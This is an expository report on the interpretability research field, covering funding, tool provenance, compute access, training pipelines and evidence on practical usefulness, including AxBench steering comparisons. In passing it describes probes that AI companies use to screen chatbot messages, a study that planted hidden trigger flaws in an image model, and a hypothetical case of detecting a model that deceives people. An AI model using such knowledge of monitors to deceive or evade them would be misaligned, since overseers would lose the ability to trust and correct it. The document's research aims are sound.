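Goodfire's three funding rounds show that professional investors expect interpretability to become valuable, not that customers already value it. Venture capital firms expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make very large returns, so they can reasonably back a company with almost no sales. OpenAI's interest also shows that investors could make several times their money by selling Goodfire to a large AI developer, even if Silico never found many users.

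Investors' public statements are even weaker evidence. When Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million round, a Menlo investor praised the company for helping businesses understand and control their AI systems, but Menlo would profit if others believed this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable, and his opinion carries some weight because Anthropic does this research itself. Anthropic also made its first direct investment in another startup by joining the round, but it put in only $1 million, or 2% of the total, which is too little to show much confidence in Goodfire's sales.

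Revenue would be better evidence, especially if customers renewed. Suppose ten companies each pay Goodfire $100,000 for a trial. That $1 million in revenue shows curiosity. If eight of them leave after a year and the other two pay the same as before, revenue from the original ten falls to $200,000, and most of them evidently didn't find the product worth keeping. Investors divide the second year's revenue from the original customers by the first year's to get "net dollar retention," which here is 20%.

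Goodfire doesn't seem to have published figures on customer demand comparable to Baseten's. When Baseten raised $3 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, it reported that its annual recurring revenue had tripled since an earlier round the same year and that its net dollar retention was above 400%, meaning that existing customers were spending more than four times as much as before. TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models* also names Canva, Coinbase, Datadog and HubSpot as customers. The revenue and retention figures are Baseten's own, and they measure demand for running AI models, not how many of its customers want Goodfire's monitor.

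The most useful evidence for a prospective buyer would be another customer's comparison of the product with a cheaper alternative. Rakuten could provide this by publishing how much personal data the probes missed over a year, how much a simple text classifier would have missed, and whether Rakuten kept paying for the product.

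## Who builds the methods and the software?

University researchers invented the most popular explanation methods and, with nonprofit researchers, built much of the free software for studying the internals of language models. Companies developed circuit analysis, helped make sparse autoencoders popular, and lead the work on the largest models. Universities and nonprofits therefore do much of the development work, but whether they do most of it depends on whether we count papers, citations, software or large-scale results.

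### The explanation tools

LIME and SHAP both came from the University of Washington. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues published LIME in 2016, and SHAP followed a year later. According to SHAP's own description, reproduced on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, the package's algorithms and charts came mainly from Su-In Lee's lab at the university and from Microsoft Research.

SHAP also built on older work. Its description lists seven methods that it unifies, including a regression technique from 2001, a blog post about random forests, and LIME. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick developed another of the seven. Datta and Sen later cofounded TruEra, one of the older vendors of explanation tools.

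Companies built the other well-known toolkits: IBM's AIX360, Meta's Captum, Microsoft's InterpretML and Google's What-If Tool. Such toolkits often package methods from elsewhere. AIX360 started with eight explanation methods and added LIME and SHAP in version 0.2.0, according to its version history, Trusted-AI's *Releases*. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* describes the aim of giving everyone who uses PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks, easy access to the best existing methods. The introductory example on the Captum website uses integrated gradients, a method from researchers at Google.

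| Tool | Where it began | Who looks after it | License | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | University of Washington | Its first author | BSD-2 | No code changes from July 2024 to at least May 2025 |
| SHAP | University of Washington and Microsoft Research | A community of contributors | MIT | Version 0.52.0, May 2026 |
| AIX360 | IBM | A Linux Foundation project | Apache 2.0 | Still at version 0.3.0 in May 2026 |
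| Captum | Meta | Meta | BSD-3 | Version 0.8.0, 2025 |

All four licenses let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for free, with few conditions. A bank can build SHAP into its credit system without paying or telling anyone, which is one reason it is hard to find out how many banks have done so.

LIME shows that a popular tool may get little maintenance. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lime*, the code is still in Ribeiro's personal GitHub account. By May 2025, nearly 12,000 people had bookmarked it, and 124 reported problems and requests were still open. The software can stop working when packages it relies on change, even though the method doesn't go out of date.

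### How SHAP got from a university lab to banks

The idea of using Shapley values to explain predictions was in the academic literature by 2014, when Štrumbelj and Kononenko published a version of it. Lee's lab and Microsoft Research added a fast, exact algorithm for models made of decision trees. They also made SHAP work directly with the most common packages for building these models, so a data scientist could explain a model with a few extra lines of code.

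This convenience probably mattered a great deal. For *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most popular type was feature attribution, which 24 of them had used. Asked why they chose a method, 18 cited easy implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to respond. Still, the result suggests that the people who write the software and its documentation strongly influence which methods companies adopt.

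Scott Lundberg, the SHAP paper's first author, did much of the early programming. He made 852 (37%) of the 2,287 code changes that Ecosyste.ms had recorded by 2025. IBM then added SHAP to its own toolkit, which gave companies another way to get it. By 2024, SHAP was widely used in UK finance, according to the Bank of England's survey.

By then, SHAP had new maintainers. Users had set up a "community fork," a separate copy of the code that they could repair themselves. According to SHAP's *Releases*, these users fixed failing tests and added support for a newer version of Python, and in 2023 the maintainers merged their work into the main package. The fork suggests that the original developers were no longer keeping up with a tool that many companies relied on. In the notes for a March 2024 version, the maintainers asked for more people to join them.

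SHAP's maintenance seems to have recovered. Its *Release notes* (2026) list 32 first-time contributors to the May 2026 version. Many of them made small changes, such as fixing a typo or adding a test, so the package still depends on a few regulars. According to Ecosyste.ms, reported problems took almost three years on average to close over the project's life, but only 13 days in the most recent year. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a problem reported within the past year can't have taken three years to close.

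This work is hard to assign to a sector. Only 28 of SHAP's 270 code contributors, about 10%, used an academic email address. Most of the rest used personal addresses or hid theirs, so they could be bank employees, students or people between jobs. The May 2026 notes credit two people and Claude with one of the larger changes, a rewrite of the code that connects Python to faster compiled routines. Counting this as a contribution by Anthropic would be misleading, because the company presumably had no part in deciding to improve SHAP.

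Email addresses are even less informative for LIME. The method came from a university, but Ecosyste.ms found an academic address for only 1 of LIME's 60 contributors. The share was higher for Captum, a company project, at 5 of 127. These counts also give equal weight to someone who fixed one spelling mistake and someone who wrote half the program.

### How IBM gave its toolkit to the public

AIX360 went in the other direction, from a company to a nonprofit. IBM released it as free software in 2019, with an accompanying paper by 20 authors. A year later, IBM donated it to a branch of the Linux Foundation, then called LF AI, which hosts shared software projects. LF AI (2020) promised governance that would not favor any one company. This can make a project more attractive to IBM's competitors, who might not want to improve software that IBM controls.

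IBM had commercial reasons to give the toolkits away. In the announcement, an IBM vice president promoted them alongside Watson OpenScale, a paid IBM product that also helped customers explain their models. A data scientist who learned the free tools might later persuade an employer to buy the paid one.

AIX360 doesn't seem to have thrived since the donation. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data* credits it with 139 contributors from 21 organizations and does not mark it as archived. But in May 2026 the latest release was still version 0.3.0, which added explanations for data that changes over time.

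The installation instructions are also out of date. PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists Python 3.6 for the toolkit's SHAP option, but Python's developers stopped supporting that version in 2021. SHAP has required Python 3.11 or later since November 2025, so a company that follows the instructions will get a version of SHAP that is several years old and lacks the recent fixes.

Two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that companies may still be using AIX360 more. Captum, which Meta kept, isn't developing especially quickly either. Its website carries a 2026 copyright notice from Meta, but Anaconda's download page, *captum*, showed a gap of about 15 months between versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0.

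### Tools for model internals

Researchers who study model internals need different software, and much of it comes from outside large companies. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) identifies TransformerLens and nnsight as the two standard libraries for reading and changing activations.

TransformerLens rebuilds a language model with access points throughout the network. A researcher can record the activations at any point, replace them, and see how the output changes. The parts have the same names in every model, so an experiment on one is easy to repeat on another. But someone has to rebuild each new type of model first. The other library, nnsight, avoids this by wrapping the original model. It can also send an experiment to a remote service that runs models too large for the researcher's computer.

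| Tool | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reads and changes activations in rebuilt models | Neel Nanda, after leaving Anthropic |
| nnsight | Reads and changes activations in original models | The National Deep Inference Fabric, a university-led project |
| SAELens | Trains and tests sparse autoencoders | Joseph Bloom, later at the nonprofit Decode Research |
| Neuronpedia | Lets people browse, test and share features online | Decode Research |
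| Gemma Scope | Provides trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing software | Maps how features lead to an output | Anthropic, with Decode Research |

These projects depend on one another. SAELens grew out of TransformerLens, and Neuronpedia displays features from many groups' autoencoders. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software in May 2025, people could use it through Neuronpedia, so the company relied partly on a small nonprofit to make its method usable by others.

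Outsiders can do more with an interpretability tool when the company also releases the model it was built for. Google DeepMind published autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2, an open-weight model, so outsiders can download both and run new experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic published websites for browsing features from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Visitors can read example text that activates a feature, but they can't test the feature on a new sentence because they don't have access to those models' activations.

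Nakauchi's survey also covers software from Meta's and Intel's research groups, so companies are well represented among the smaller tools. The survey favors software that is easy to find and use, and it doesn't measure how many people use each tool, so it is good evidence of what is available but not of who does most of the development.

### Who had the ideas first

University researchers started using probes on language models around 2016, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field. For example, they trained probes to detect parts of speech to find out whether a network had learned grammar.

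Academics also found that probe results could be misleading. In some experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. A powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself and reveal very little about the network. Researchers responded with better comparisons and simpler probes. Probing, which academics developed to study grammar, is now one of the most practical safety tools inside AI companies. Google and Anthropic use probes to screen chatbot messages.

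Circuit analysis more plausibly started in a company. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image model's answer. Other researchers were beginning to distrust those maps. Some of the team then moved to Anthropic and began to study language models.

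The approach showed how parts of a network work together, whereas earlier work had mostly described them one at a time. In one of Anthropic's early results, researchers studied how a language model given the sequence "ABABA" can predict that "B" comes next. They found that some parts of the network find an earlier "A" and others identify what came after it.

However, the break with academic research was smaller than it looked. Language researchers at universities had been linking a network's behavior to individual neurons and layers for years, and many had tested their conclusions by interfering with the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the technique to a paper from that year, but two papers had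 already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Some academics were annoyed by this. One joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again." Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older academic tradition, so they had some interest in defending it. But they cite specific earlier papers whose dates are easy to check.

Several groups developed sparse autoencoders for language models. University researchers had been making word representations sparser and easier to read since at least 2018. In the fall of 2023, two teams published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. Hoagy Cunningham led one team, which included Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, then a nonprofit. The other team was at Anthropic, and its paper had more influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 pieces of follow-up work from 2024, by groups that included OpenAI,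 Google DeepMind and the nonprofit EleutherAI.

Companies have therefore contributed ideas as well as engineering. Universities developed probes and tested them critically. OpenAI and Anthropic turned scattered work on network components into an ambitious research program and attracted many people to it. scasper (2023), in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, linked a surge of interest in 2022 to Anthropic and two nonprofits, ARC and Redwood Research. A Redwood employee replied that ARC's work wasn't really interpretability, so a list of the main organizations depends on how one defines the field.

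### What the counts show

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) gathers the largest collection of papers, 5,199 published by the end of 2022. The dataset doesn't show who builds the methods and software, because it records each paper's field of study, such as medicine or law, but not where its authors worked. It also probably misses a lot of work on model internals, because the search terms included "feature attribution" and "saliency" but not "probe" or "circuit."

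In Jacovi's citation data, the two computer science papers that explanation researchers cited most were those that introduced LIME and SHAP. Of the ten most cited, nine had at least one author at a university or public research institute, and three had at least one at Google or Facebook. Universities clearly had more influence than companies among researchers, at least until 2022.

The closest study of author affiliations covers language-processing research in general. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 16,226 papers, or 28%, had at least one author in industry, and 1,574, or 3%, had no academic author. The study divides authors into academic and industry, so it can't show how much nonprofits contribute.

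| What we count | University or nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing papers with at least one author from the sector, 2000–2024 | 97% | 28% |
| Ten papers most cited by explanation researchers in computer science, up to 2022 | 9 | 3 |
| Authors of a major 2025 review of mechanistic interpretability | 22 | 7 |

The first two rows add up to more than the total because joint papers count for both sectors. Of the 16,226 language-processing papers with an industry author, 14,652 (90%) also had an academic one.

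Companies' share of the papers depends heavily on how we count these joint papers. It is 28% if every paper with an industry author counts as an industry paper, 15% if each joint paper counts as half academic and half industry, and 3% if only papers without academic authors count.

The last row of the table comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which describes what the field still has to solve. Of its 29 authors, 13 worked at nonprofits, nine at universities and seven at companies. Six of the 13 nonprofit authors were at Apollo Research, where the paper's lead authors worked. Without them, the split would be nine from universities, seven from nonprofits and seven from companies, which seems to be weaker support for the claim about universities and nonprofits.

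Apollo is also hard to classify now, because it launched a monitoring product in February 2026. If we counted its six authors as company employees, companies would have the most authors with 13, followed by universities with nine and nonprofits with seven. In any case, one review's author list is not a representative sample of the field, because the lead authors chose whom to invite, and people who enjoy writing reviews may differ from those who build software.

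### Work that paper counts miss

Paper counts probably exaggerate the role of universities, because academics need publications more than company researchers do. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, most of the mechanistic interpretability community shared its work through blogs, online forums, chat groups and invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing because they feared it would help others build more dangerous AI.

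Databases can also miss much of what researchers do publish. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned nine publications from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in the same two years, and it labeled 19% of them, or about 117, as mechanistic interpretability. The model disagreed with the researchers on 12% of a small sample of questions, and it could include papers that never use the exact phrase. Even so, the keyword search found only 32 papers and clearly missed most of the field.

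Companies' internal tools are even harder to count. If Google improves the probes in Gemini, the work may never appear in a paper or in public code, and a small university group that publishes three papers over the same period might seem to have done more. Companies' contributions can also be overestimated, because a company's blog post can attract more attention than a better academic paper.

Companies have an advantage in large-scale work on their own closed models. Outsiders can't train a sparse autoencoder on Claude without Anthropic's help, for example. But they can do large-scale work on open-weight models. EleutherAI released autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B in 2024 and planned to move on to the 70-billion-parameter version. Goodfire released one for Llama 3.3 70B in early 2025.

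### People move between sectors

Even a complete count would be hard to divide by organization, because researchers change jobs and one organization benefits from skills they developed at another. Hoagy Cunningham worked on sparse autoencoders outside the large AI companies, then led the Anthropic studies that showed how probes can reduce the computation safety classifiers need. Nanda started TransformerLens between jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tom McGrath went from DeepMind to Goodfire.

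The affiliation printed on a paper may be out of date or incomplete. *Open Problems* lists Jeff Wu at Anthropic but notes that Wu did the work before joining. The survey of explainability papers lists its first author, Michal Moshkovitz, as a Google researcher but gives an email address at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Whether Moshkovitz is counted under a company or a university therefore depends on whether the count uses affiliations or email addresses. Moshkovitz's nine co-authors worked at Google, Bosch, eBay, Amazon, Microsoft, Harvard, Duke and Rutgers.

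## Who supplies the money, the models and the trained people?

Universities and nonprofits that study the internals of AI models get much of their money from governments and philanthropic donors, but they rely on companies for most of their models. Doctoral programs and short training courses supply many of the researchers, some of whom later join AI companies. Those companies also benefit from free software and published methods. The evidence that universities and nonprofits depend on companies is strongest for models. It is weakest for people, because there is little data on where trainees go to work.

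### Public money

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started planning a program on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a collection of explanation software. Teams from universities and companies built models that produce explanations for their decisions, studied the psychology of explanation, and tested the results in data analysis and autonomous systems. A company, Charles River Analytics, led one team under a four-year contract worth almost $8 million, with Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst among its partners. Public funding for interpretability therefore doesn't always go mainly to universities.

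In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers run experiments on large models using shared computers. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University, which leads the project. The money comes in stages. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF had committed about $6.2 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start, for work lasting until April 2028.

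The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA program on interpretability, control and robustness. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* attributes the call to the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work. Breaking Defense noted that the plan recommended actions but did not order them, though DARPA and NSF later created a program called AI Forge.

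DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, lists five interpretability challenges. One is to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, so that operators can predict how it will behave under stress. Another is to explain why an AI system failed after a long series of steps, without access to its internals.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (June 2026), a request for information from universities, described projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expected to fund several a year. GovSignals Network's *About AI Forge* gave a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, and in late August it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The organizers have since published second-round challenges, including two on interpretability, but they don't seem to have announced any awards.

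Even if DARPA funded ten projects at the first-round limit, the total would be $15 million, a tenth of what Goodfire raised from investors in February 2026. That money would also have to cover the program's other research areas. The short projects are another drawback for universities, because a one-year award can't support a student through a doctorate, which usually takes several years.

Other federal support is uncertain. The American Institute of Physics reported in its coverage of the Action Plan that NSF's budget request would add money for AI in many research directorates while cutting those directorates' overall budgets by 40% to 75%. Congress decides the final budget, but such cuts could leave a computer science department with a new AI grant and less money for its other work.

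British support is mostly for broader AI research. The UK opened its AI Research Resource to proposals for supercomputer time in July 2025, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*. The same month, the government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI safe, with backers that included the AI company Anthropic.

### Philanthropic money

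Philanthropic donors are especially important to nonprofits. The largest donor to AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research, including several interpretability topics, and planned to spend about $40 million. That budget is more than four times NSF's grant for NDIF, but it covered many kinds of safety research, so it is hard to tell how much went to interpretability.

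### What researchers can't do with a closed model

Probes read a model's activations and steering changes them, so outsiders can't use either on a closed chatbot that returns only its answers. Circuit analysis often uses gradients too, which measure how much a small change to one activation would change the output. Calculating them requires the model's parameters.

Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers often justify interpretability by citing the risks of the most powerful models, even though many of those models are closed.

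Outsiders therefore mostly study open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Nonprofits release some too. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of research models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers could see when a network learned something. The largest has only 12 billion parameters, so it can't show how the leading models work.

Many researchers study small models even when larger ones are available. For *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%. They suggest that the cost and engineering work of running large models are part of the reason, though they had an interest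 in this explanation because they were presenting a system meant to solve those problems. Some researchers may also prefer small models because they are easier to understand fully.

The cost of running large models is an obstacle. Each parameter typically takes two bytes of memory, so a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte just to load. A high-end GPU, the chip used to run these models, might have 80 gigabytes.

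| Model | Memory for the parameters | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 gigabytes | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 gigabytes | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 gigabytes | 11 |
| A 530-billion-parameter model | 1,060 gigabytes | 14 |

These are minimums, because experiments also need memory for activations and sometimes for gradients. A university lab with four of these GPUs could run the 70-billion-parameter Llama but not the 405-billion one. The lab would also need software to split a large model across many chips, and someone who could fix that software when it failed.

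### How researchers share a large model

NDIF solves part of this problem by loading a model once and letting many people experiment on it. Suppose a researcher wants to know what three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do. They write a few lines of code using nnsight, the software library NDIF runs on, to set those neurons to a high value while the model completes the phrase "The truth is the".

The software records each step of the experiment and where in the network it belongs, then sends this record to NDIF. NDIF runs the model, changes the three neurons at the right point, and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In this example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the change reverses the meaning of the model's output, so it might produce "lie" instead of "truth."

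An experiment can take less than a second, so one copy of the model can serve many people. If 20 teams each loaded their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B, they would need at least 220 of the GPUs in the table. They would need 11 if they shared one copy, although they might have to wait for one another.

The service is free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Anyone can run nnsight on their own computers. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or nnsight. This is good evidence that researchers value the software, but it doesn't show how many needed the shared computers.

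NDIF is also fairly small. In June 2026 it had eight large GPUs in one machine and 24 smaller ones in six others. It listed four models, all from companies: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The newest, R1, was about 17 months old. NDIF can load other models on request, but researchers who stick to the listed ones study systems well behind the best available.

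Universities may get more resources through AI Forge, a DARPA program that promises them access to "frontier-scale compute and models." In the first round, they could request cloud computing and credits for using models. But credits for using a closed chatbot don't give researchers access to its activations, which most interpretability research needs. The program will help such research on closed models only if companies also agree to provide access to the models' internals.

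### Where the researchers come from

Doctoral programs train many interpretability researchers, and public grants help pay for this training. NSF expects NDIF to train graduate students and provide teaching materials. NDIF also runs workshops and courses with a network of 63 universities and colleges. AI Forge projects can pay for student stipends, tuition and postdoctoral salaries, but only US citizens and permanent residents can lead the projects. Foreign researchers need approval to take other roles, which could slow labs that recruit heavily from abroad.

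Companies pay for some doctoral students too. In October 2026, Mace AI (2026) announced that it was funding a single student at the University of Virginia, in a lab that studies interpretability and ways of evaluating AI agents. The renewable fellowship covers one academic year. Greg Frank, the company's chief scientist, argued that university researchers can develop methods that others can inspect and verify. This is a sensible reason to pay for outside research, because customers may distrust a method that only its seller has tested.

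Shorter programs help people enter the field without a doctorate, or while working on one. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. ARENA, a course of about a month in London, teaches the programming skills needed for AI safety research and spends much of its time on interpretability. Nonprofits run both programs, but some MATS mentors work at AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, has supervised many MATS projects on interpretability. A company researcher can therefore influence what trainees study well before they apply for jobs.

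Interpretability was very popular in these programs in 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay from that year by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June were on interpretability. Apart Research, another nonprofit, drew about three times as many people to its interpretability hackathons as to its others. Interpretability projects were also among the hardest to get into at MATS, and Ségerie observed that some people lost motivation after being turned down.

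Ségerie argued that too many beginners chose interpretability over more useful safety research, so he had a reason to pick striking examples. He also taught at safety bootcamps and regretted steering so many students toward the subject. Still, the examples suggest that the field had plenty of interested beginners but too few mentors and places. Comparable counts for recent ARENA or MATS groups don't seem to exist, and interests may have changed since.

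It is also unclear how many trainees end up at companies. In MATS's own surveys, roughly four in five former participants work in AI safety, but this includes jobs at nonprofits, universities and government institutes. Well-known researchers such as Hoagy Cunningham have moved to companies, but a few examples don't show how common this is or how many people move the other way.

### Do companies depend on outsiders, or outsiders on companies?

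One view is that universities and nonprofits supply a public good, which anyone can use whether or not they helped pay for it. If Google paid for improvements to nnsight, Anthropic could use them for free, so each company has a reason to let someone else pay. Governments and donors can fund this work instead. DARPA makes a similar case for AI Forge, saying the problems the program addresses "lack immediate commercial payoff" and are therefore underfunded. It wants the resulting software released under open-source licenses that let others, including companies, reuse it.

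This argument is stronger for research with a clear commercial payoff. Google and Anthropic were willing to develop probes because probes replaced more expensive checks. Companies have less reason to pay for shared research software or for independent attempts to reproduce their results.

The opposing view is that outsiders depend on companies for models and jobs, and let those companies influence what they study. AI Forge offers some support for this, since companies clearly influenced the publicly funded program, though they probably didn't control it. Eight leading AI companies joined government officials at the workshop that set its research challenges, and the program's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*, tells companies that they can use the universities' best talent on problems they share. But officials from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies also took part, and the agencies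 wanted research that companies weren't already doing.

The dependence is much clearer for models. All four models NDIF lists came from companies, and a university with a grant of a few million dollars can't train a replacement for the largest. If Meta, Google and the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep studying the models they had already downloaded, but they would gradually become less able to check whether their findings applied to new ones. If university research stopped instead, companies could still study their own models with existing software. They would probably notice the loss more slowly, as people who knew how to use that software became harder to hire.

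## Why does so much interpretability research go unused?

Much interpretability research goes unused because simpler methods, such as giving a model clearer instructions or testing its behavior, often work better for the same task. Researchers also have little incentive to compare their methods with these simpler ones, and many companies lack the skills or access to apply the findings. Critics were making most of these points by 2023. Probes have since become a clear exception, while sparse autoencoders have done worse in practical tests than their supporters hoped.

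### The critics of 2023

In February 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper began a 12-part series arguing that interpretability research was "not very productive" and might stay that way. Researchers had published thousands of papers, but engineers used few of the results in real systems. Casper admitted to wording the claim provocatively and accepted that exploratory research is necessary. But Casper thought that because making AI safe is an engineering problem, a field that aims to help with it should have produced more tools that engineers found useful.

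Casper mainly blamed weak evaluation. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an image model that seems to detect dogs. Showing that it responds to pictures of dogs is a start, but it may also respond to things nobody thought to test. A better test is to remove the neuron and see whether the model gets worse at recognizing dogs. Casper searched a leading 2021 machine-learning conference for papers with "interpretability" in the title, found four, and judged that none had tested its method on anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, though Casper didn't handpick it.

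Casper and several colleagues also gave an example of a more practical test. They planted 12 hidden flaws in an image model, each of which made it misclassify images containing a particular trigger. They tested whether nine interpretability methods could help people pick the right trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied to Casper that useful tools might be waiting for components that didn't exist yet. Neel Nanda gave the example of superposition, in which neural networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Nanda thought researchers had to understand superposition before they could make much sense of circuits in language models.

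Greenblatt's reply only partly defended the field. He wouldn't worry about a lack of tools if researchers had a clear plan for building the missing components. But he thought many researchers motivated by AI risk had only a rough idea that their work would be useful, which made it hard to tell whether the work was going well.

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie was more critical in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published later that year. He had never seen anyone in industry use Grad-CAM, a well-known method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. He had also organized two hackathons on models that rely on coincidental patterns. Such methods should suit this problem, but nobody used interpretability, even though he strongly encouraged it. Ségerie acknowledged this was weak evidence. One reader who had worked at a computer vision startup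 disagreed, because people there commonly used visualizations.

Ségerie's main argument was that people could achieve most goals of interpretability more easily without it. For example, if a company announced that it had caught its model deceiving people, he would expect the company to have found out by prompting the model, not by studying its activations.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ségerie answered that this argument could justify almost any research, so people still have to compare particular projects' prospects. Ngo's point is a good reason to keep funding some interpretability research, but not a reason for companies to adopt methods that don't yet help them.

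Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie reviewed his own essay and wrote that some of its claims were now wrong. He said he had become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. These can separate concepts that share the same neurons, so they were a possible answer to superposition, the obstacle Nanda had described. But Ségerie still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods at a realistic practical task.

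### Other researchers do use the findings

Ségerie and Casper were mostly concerned with engineering, but some critics also doubted that interpretability influenced other AI research. Mosbach and colleagues tested this with their citation graph and survey. They started with every paper published at two leading language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2023, then added the papers that cited these or were cited by them. A classifier sorted the added papers by topic. In two checks, it correctly judged whether a paper was about interpretability 78% and 88% of the time.

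Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field. The researchers read the titles and abstracts of 456 of these outside papers, all of which an automated measure had rated as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed a new method. For example, some new ways to reduce bias in language models drew on datasets for measuring stereotypes. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work.

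In the survey, 60% of respondents who didn't work on interpretability said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought recent progress in language processing would have been possible without it, but slower. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they had read more of the ordinary papers as well as the famous ones.

These findings are weaker evidence about companies. The researchers defined interpretability broadly enough to include datasets for measuring stereotypes, which most engineers wouldn't call interpretability tools. Doctoral students made up 41% of the survey's respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher.

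Orgad and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that the field's influence is mostly conceptual. This is a fair reading of the citations, since other papers most often cite the influential interpretability papers as background. But it leaves out the many new methods that built on interpretability findings.

### Prompting beat most interpretability methods at steering

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tested practical value more directly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with writing better prompts and fine-tuning a model on examples, both of which companies already do.

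They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and hundreds of concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the model include a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. If the concept was baseball and the instruction was to explain how to boil an egg, a good reply would explain this clearly and mention baseball. Another language model gave each reply a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

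$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and one that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the egg.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The detection figures below show how often a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would get 50%.

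| Method | How it works | Steering score (out of 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs a language model in words | 0.89 | 93% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added parameters | 0.62 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one pattern of activations for both tasks | 0.54 | 94% |
| Difference in means | Compares average activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 94% |
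| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature labeled with the concept | 0.17 | 70% |
| Probe | Uses the weights of a trained classifier | 0.10 | 94% |

Prompting steered the models best, and its average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. The sparse autoencoders scored about the same on both models. ReFT-r1, which the researchers developed themselves, was the only interpretability method that came close to fine-tuning.

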